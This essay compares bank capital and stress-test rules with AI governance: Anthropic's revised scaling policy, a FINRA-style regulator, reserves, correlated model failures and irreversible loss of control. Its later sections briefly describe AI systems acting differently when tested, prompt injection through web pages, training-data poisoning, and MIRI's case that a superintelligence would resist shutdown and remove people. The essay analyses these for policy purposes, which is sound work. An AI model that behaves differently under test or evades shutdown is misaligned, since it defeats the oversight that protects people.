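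As part of the plan, regulators would consider lowering minimum requirements on domestic lending to offset the 2% neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB). Like the offset the UK planned in 2019, this would improve the buffers by making more of banks' capital releasable.

The timing is harder to defend, because the Bank published the plan on the same day it warned that several weaknesses in the financial system could cause trouble at once. It also said that cutting requirements much further would endanger financial stability and growth, because markets would lose confidence in banks more quickly when losses came. The Bank has at least published its benchmark and its reasons, so outsiders can see how far it is moving and debate the changes before they take effect. It plans further consultations in the first half of 2027.

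### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI developers have written most of their own safety commitments and can change them much faster than regulators can change bank rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements. Like the limits on bank dividends, the policy set out in advance what would trigger a costly restriction.

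Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the general promise. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what the company thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic committed to publishing safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, but would delay development only in narrower circumstances, mainly if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A revision in April added that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which adds little because any company may stop its own work.

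Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards could set the pace and make the world more dangerous. It also said that model evaluations had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

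The argument about competition has some force, but it supports a common rule more than it supports dropping a promise. Regulators addressed a similar problem with bank dividends by setting a limit for all banks. A commitment to delay only when comfortably ahead gives the least protection in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI had made a similar reservation in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

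The new reporting duties may still be worth having, because outsiders can more easily check whether a company published a report than whether it would really have paused. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise in a crisis, but the revision shows that the promise was easy to remove. By contrast, the Fed needed a proposal, months of public comment and a recorded vote to change its stress test, and Barr could publish detailed objections before the vote. This slow procedure makes the tests harder to update, but it also makes it harder for anyone to weaken them without the public noticing.

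### A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA

If companies cannot reliably bind themselves, someone else has to hold them to a common standard. Proposals made in 2026 would give this job to a self-regulatory body for AI developers, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects the firms and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules.

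Such a body could pay for scarce experts whom a government department could not afford. It could also revise its tests faster than an agency that must use notice and comment, which helps when a new test can become obsolete in its first use. Most importantly, brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. Unlike a voluntary body, a compulsory one for AI would address Anthropic's complaint about less careful competitors, at least within one country.

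The obvious criticism is that the industry would be regulating itself. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm can easily threaten its budget. An AI body might depend on half a dozen developers for most of its money and expertise, and they would share an interest in mild rules. They could also use the body to set standards too expensive for new competitors to meet. Government oversight reduces these dangers only if the government understands the technology well enough to reject a bad rule.

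FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his enormous fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. An AI body that could inspect only released models would similarly be unable to inspect the more capable ones that developers use internally.

The law also limits the power of private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator trying to halt a dangerous training run within hours would probably need a government agency that could review its decision just as fast.

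### The White House accord

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

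These dates make the accord more concrete than most earlier promises, since anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors would be in place a month before the standards, and an audit is of little use until the auditor knows what to check. The companies would also choose and pay their auditors, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. The accord deals with controls and inspection, so even full compliance would not create a reserve for use after an accident.

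The accord may not last either, because a later president could easily drop it. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023 and issued an executive order that required some developers to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

| Safeguard | Who can loosen it | What they have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| US stress test rules | A majority of the Fed's board | Publish a proposal, consider comments and vote |
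| UK bank capital requirements | Committees of the Bank of England | Consult publicly |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Approve and publish a new version |
| White House accord | Any company that signed, or the president | Nothing, because it is voluntary |

### What independence contributed

Central banks can resist pressure to loosen rules partly because politicians cannot easily dismiss their leaders or cut their budgets. Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the Fed pays its costs from its own income rather than asking Congress for money. This independence helps most with unpopular decisions whose benefits come late or never become visible, such as the Bank of England's departure from the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB) formula before 2020.

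The Fed's independence did not prevent the recent loosening, but it seems to have slowed it and exposed it to criticism, which is worth something. Tarullo expected that if a stress test was flexible enough to work well, its capital requirements would change with the party in the White House. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their important regulations for White House review, exempting the Fed's interest rate decisions but not its bank regulation. Barr gave up the post of vice chair for supervision that month to avoid a dispute over it, and Bowman, whom Trump chose for the job, has led the changes since. But Barr remained a governor and could keep voting against them and explaining why.

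No AI body has comparable protection. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government ministry, its US counterpart belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the EU's AI Office sits within the European Commission. Ministers or other political leaders control their budgets and can change their priorities, however expert and candid their staff may be. A legislature could fund such a body through a levy on developers, give its leaders long fixed terms and require it to publish its findings. It would also have to give the body power over developers, because independence adds little if an institute can only advise.

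## Where the comparison between banks and AI holds and where it fails

Even an independent AI regulator with strong legal powers could use bank rules only where AI harms resemble bank losses. Some do, because thousands of organisations depend on a handful of models and one flaw can hurt them all at once, much as falling house prices hurt every bank that held mortgage securities. Reserves help only those who survive to use them, so the resemblance is weakest for harms from which nobody recovers.

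### Whether one reserve could cover different losses

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, make the most detailed case that AI has no equivalent of capital. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but wrote in a personal capacity. They start from the formula banks use for the average loss on a loan:

expected loss = chance of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

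For an AI agent that can move money or change records, they substitute

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity falls if the operator can detect the harm and undo it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with a 0.1% chance of a harmful action at each, which gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one. A harmful action does $10,000 of damage to each of 50 accounts, or $500,000 in total. If the operator has an 80% chance of detecting the damage and can then undo 90% of it, the expected harm is about $13,300. If nobody can undo the damage, detecting it afterwards does not reduce it, and the expected harm is about $47,600.

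Banks cover average losses through interest charges and provisions, and hold capital against the much larger losses of a bad year. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no counterpart to this capital. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. But an AI agent might leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in one session, and they see no defensible rate for converting one of these harms into another. The protections are not interchangeable either, since spare human reviewers cannot restore a deleted database.

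The problem of converting injuries and deaths into money is overstated. Courts and insurers price injuries every day, and US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). However, the value placed on a life only helps a government decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and does not make money a substitute for the people who die.

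Money can serve as a reserve against AI harms that money can repair, but other harms need different reserves, such as backups or trained staff. Much of capital's appeal is that a bank regulator can require it without knowing which kind of loss is coming. Reserves that work against only some harms lack this advantage, so a health ministry choosing between generators and spare hospital beds has to guess which kind of crisis it will face.

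### What auditors and past losses can tell a regulator

Mehta, who proposed the safety buffers modelled on Basel III, accepts that an AI model's capability is not a balance-sheet quantity. An auditor can check a bank's figures against each other, because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital, and against borrowers' records, where its loans also appear. Auditors have no comparable way to check Mehta's scores for AI models.

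Even the computing power used to train a model is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the work it repeated after a training run failed. Suppose a developer used 0.80 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its final run, 0.15 × 10²⁶ on artificial data and 0.10 × 10²⁶ on repeated work. Its total is 0.80 × 10²⁶ if only the final run counts, which is below a 10²⁶ threshold, and 1.05 × 10²⁶ if all three count, which is above it. Training compute is also an unreliable guide to danger. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding.

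Bank capital can mislead auditors too, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating developers whose spending exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Ordinary accounts record spending fairly well, so a regulator can use it to decide whom to supervise, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's models are. Auditors can check readiness more easily than danger, for example by timing how long a hospital keeps working without its computers.

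The shortage of past losses is a similar problem in both fields. Miles and colleagues had two centuries of income data and still could not say how much capital banks should hold against the rarest disasters. Nagaraj and Lee call their figures illustrative and describe estimating real ones as the central open problem. But a regulator can often study the consequences of an accident without knowing how likely its cause is. For example, hospitals have lost access to their computers before, and regulators can learn from those cases even if AI played no part in them. No such records exist for a permanent loss of human control over AI.

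### Prices, speed and rescue

A bank's investors and lenders constantly reprice its shares and loans, and their judgement can be more accurate than the official ratios. Mehta notes that no market prices the risks an AI developer creates in this way. Catastrophe bonds could put a price on the risk of some accidents. Developers also have investors, but these care mainly about the company's own losses, and a more dangerous model may raise the share price if it also raises expected profits. A market also could not put a useful price on human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. Mehta's objection seems largely right, although market discipline in banking can also take the form of a run.

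Mehta's next concern is speed, because AI changes much faster than credit. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that few government officials understand the technology. Mehta's danger thresholds would tighten controls quickly, but only for dangers someone has already defined. Standing reserves are a better answer because they do not require good timing. A hospital that can work on paper for three days does not have to update its procedures whenever a developer releases a model, though three days may eventually be too short if attackers become more capable.

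The lack of a backstop for AI is the most serious limit Mehta identifies in the comparison. When banks exhaust their buffers, a central bank can lend them newly created money. Mehta sees no equivalent instrument that would work after a misaligned AI system has spread.

After smaller accidents, governments can compensate victims, send emergency staff or arrange for another company to take over a failed developer's customers, as Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. But they cannot produce trained staff or spare computing capacity as quickly as a central bank can create money.

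The closest proposal to a backstop for loss of control is an "off switch" for frontier AI. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence, says this would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree beforehand who could order a shutdown. MIRI argues that the switch would also help in lesser emergencies, such as AI systems getting stuck in loops and flooding the internet with traffic.

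A central bank can still rescue a banking system after heavy losses, whereas an off switch has to work before an AI system can evade or resist it. The switch is therefore mainly a means of prevention. In many accidents, though, it would probably be more useful to governments than a developer's cash reserve, because it could stop the harm from growing.

### Dangers that adapt to the defences

An attacker looks for the weakest defence, whereas a recession does not become worse at one bank because that bank has a weak model. Suppose a company has ten computer systems. Nine have good backups, so the failure of any one of them would cause a loss of 1, while the failure of the tenth would cause a loss of 50. If one system fails at random, the average loss is 5.9. An attacker who knows about the backups chooses the tenth and causes a loss of 50. Better backups for the other nine would not reduce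 that loss.

Banking and AI both face dangers that adapt, but the problem is much greater in degree for AI. Depositors run when they see weakness, and banks exploit badly set risk weights. Bank managers can prepare for an examination, but the loans themselves cannot respond to one, whereas an AI system may behave differently when it detects a test. An attacker can also try thousands of methods in a day, so a defence that worked last month is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

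Reserves are fairly robust against this problem if the attacker cannot reach them. An offline copy of a hospital's records helps no matter which flaw the attacker used, but the same attack may destroy a copy kept on the hospital's network.

### Many users of the same model

The banking comparison is strongest where failures happen together. Suppose 100 hospitals each rely on an AI system with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, so that one hospital a day has a failure on average. If the failures are independent, more than five hospitals fail on the same day only about once every five years, and a region with five emergency teams would nearly always cope. If all 100 use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a day, but three or four times a year all 100 hospitals fail together and five teams are far too few.

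Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the risk from widely used AI systems to that from large financial institutions. They describe attacks that hide instructions in web pages an AI agent reads, or plant harmful material in its training data. One such attack could make a great many systems malfunction, even if the model wasn't otherwise faulty and couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. The closest bank rule is the limit on lending to one counterparty, not a capital requirement. A health ministry could, for example, prevent the hospitals in a region from all relying on the same model for urgent care.

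Agents that use different models can still fail together. Nagaraj and Lee show that this may happen if the agents rely more heavily on one another's judgement under stress. A compromised agent could also use ordinary messages to persuade others to act harmfully, so blocking technical connections between them would not be enough. These results come from mathematical models with parameters chosen for illustration. They show that such failures are possible, but not how common they would be.

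### The charge of false assurance

AI ratios might be worse than no ratios, because so many of the conditions that bank ratios depend on are missing in AI. As Mehta sets out this criticism, the metrics are estimates built on other estimates, AI may change too fast for supervisors to use them, and the agency proposed to host the scheme currently has little interest in enforcement. The resulting tiers and ratios could look rigorous without making anyone safer.

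Mehta answers that the scheme borrows the function of the Basel rules but not their form. The metrics are a starting point that pilot exercises would test and correct. Regulators also needed decades of reporting from banks before they could measure the connections between them, and nobody will collect the equivalent AI data until someone asks for it.

This is a good argument for collecting data, but a weaker one for basing permissions on the scores. Mehta's pilot exercises would measure how quickly people assess an incident, how widely they adopt the fixes, how long an intruder remains undetected and how well developers report problems. But an exercise could go well on all four measures even if Effective Compute-at-Risk predicted poorly how much damage a model could do. Testing the score would require comparing it with the damage in real incidents or realistic simulations.

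False assurance has done harm even in banking, where the data are much better than in AI. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their test for years while the model behind it went out of date. An AI regulator could reduce the danger by publishing its scores as experimental and refusing to relax any safeguard because of a good score. Developers would then benefit less from good scores and have less reason to manipulate them.

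### The case that some harms allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, believe that the worst AI accident would also be the last. Their 2025 book argues that building superhuman AI would by default lead to humans losing control, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

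In its statement, MIRI argues that an AI that can complete long, difficult projects must keep working towards a goal when it meets obstacles, and that developers cannot reliably choose that goal with current training methods. It also argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people in every field) would be able to take the resources and remove the people. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

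Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between "before" and "after" that limits how much protection testing can offer. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, while after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they have an audience.

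Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the Viking 1 Mars lander to explain why plans for correcting mistakes may not help. Engineers had designed the lander to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake. A banking crisis, by contrast, normally leaves the central bank able to act.

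Critics expect researchers to learn more from weaker systems than this account suggests, and readers of Yudkowsky's essay quote several of their earlier replies. Paul Christiano expects experiments to reveal a lot about which safety methods work. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to respond. Joe Carlsmith notes that people can still learn from failures that don't end in extinction.

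Yudkowsky does not deny that such lessons help, but doubts they will be enough. As one reader points out, the disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weak systems will still apply to powerful ones, and the essay's historical examples cannot settle that. This seems right, because some space probes fail and others succeed. Their record shows that having only one attempt is dangerous, but it does not give the odds for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would go further, since they consider catastrophes from misaligned AI speculative.

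The critics dispute how likely such an accident is, but not what a reserve could do after it. Bank regulators can let a bank take more risk if it holds more capital, because the capital covers the losses. No reserve could compensate the dead or restore the authority of governments that had permanently lost control, so a developer cannot make up for a weaker safeguard against this harm by holding more money in reserve.

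Nagaraj and Lee prove a narrower version of this point. In their model, no budget for detection and repair can bring the risk of irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, so only prevention works. The proof assumes that human review cannot stop the irreversible action in time. This assumption is false for a payment that waits for a manager's approval, although that approval is itself a form of prevention.

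### The cost-benefit rule when everything is at stake

The cost-benefit rule for bank capital can be applied to larger losses. Suppose a precaution costs 0.09% of output a year, the Basel Committee's figure for one point of capital. It is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of the loss by at least 0.09% divided by the loss, measured in years of output:

| Loss | Years of output | Smallest worthwhile cut in the yearly risk |
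|---|---|---|
| Banking crisis, on the Committee's middle estimate | 0.63 | 1 in 700 |
| All future output, on the same assumptions | 21 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Everyone now alive, at $10 million each | More than 100 | Less than 1 in 110,000 |
| Unbounded | No limit | Any cut at all |

The second row shows that output is a poor measure of such a loss. At the Committee's discount rate of 5%, the end of all production counts as only 33 times as bad as a banking crisis. Jones instead values lives at $10 million each, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of output annually, if the spending worked. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1% a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

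These sums are large, but the rule still works for them. It stops being useful when the loss is unbounded, because any precaution that reduces the risk at all then has an infinite benefit. The rule therefore provides no point at which to stop adding precautions, and no way to rank one that cuts the risk by one in a hundred above one that cuts it by one in a billion.

Very large finite losses cause much the same problem. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, valued a year of life at $129,000 and assumed a population of about six billion. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of about $770 billion if humanity would otherwise last a million years, and about $770 trillion if it would last a billion. The answer depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction and how long humanity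 would otherwise last, and nobody can estimate either well.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. A planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a lot to avoid extinction and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. However, if the value of extra wealth has no upper limit, the gains from success can outweigh the chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make the technology safer, so the case for spending on prevention is more robust than any estimate of how much to spend.

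None of these calculations supports holding a reserve against extinction. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on either a compensation fund or a safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $100 per person, or about $34 billion for the US population alone. The fund is worth nothing against extinction, because it does not make extinction less likely and nobody would be left to compensate.

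### Three harms compared

The table shows how these tests apply to three possible harms. Loss of control here means a permanent loss, not a case in which an agent escapes and its developer shuts it down.

| Question | Wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks | Sudden failure of a widely used model | Permanent loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do losses share a unit? | Partly: money or hours of lost service | Mostly: hours without the model | No |
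| Can inspectors check the protection? | Yes, with drills | Yes, by switching the model off | Only in part |
| Are there past losses to study? | Yes, though attacks are changing | Some, from other outages | No |
| Do markets price the risk? | Partly, through cyber insurance | Partly, through contracts | No |
| Can supervisors keep pace? | With difficulty | Probably | Doubtful |
| Is there a backstop? | Public money and emergency staff | Other suppliers, if they have room | None afterwards |
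| Does the danger adapt? | Yes | Only if someone caused the failure | Yes, on Yudkowsky and Soares's account |
| Do failures happen together? | Often, through shared software | Yes | One failure may be enough |
| **Does a buffer help?** | **Yes, where people can repair the damage** | **Yes** | **No, except to make an early shutdown easier** |
| **Does a scenario test help?** | **Yes, if testers also attack the backups** | **Yes** | **Only to rehearse prevention** |

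Hospitals need reserves to keep their services running during a cyberattack, but they need prevention to protect their most sensitive data, because a backup can't make stolen records private again. A scenario test should cover both, and the testers should change their methods when they meet a strong defence.

The failure of a widely used model is the closest match to a bank losing its funding. Suppose one model handles 40% of the work that organisations give to AI, and three competitors handle 20% each. If each competitor could take on 10% more work than it does now, together they could absorb only 6% of the total, less than a sixth of what the failed model did. Most of its customers would go without even if they all had contracts with a second supplier. A regulator could detect this shortfall by testing many customers at once, then require suppliers to keep more spare capacity or customers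 to keep other ways of working.

A scenario exercise on permanent loss of control could reveal that nobody knows who may order a data centre to shut down, or that the order would take two days to arrive. It could not show that people would regain control of a superintelligence, because the players would have to invent the superintelligence's actions.

Reserves could still make prevention easier. MIRI warns that shutting down advanced AI will become more costly as the economy comes to depend on it. If hospitals and payment systems would stop within an hour of losing AI, a government has a strong reason to hesitate over an ambiguous warning. If they could run for a week without it, the government could order a shutdown early and accept the risk of a false alarm.
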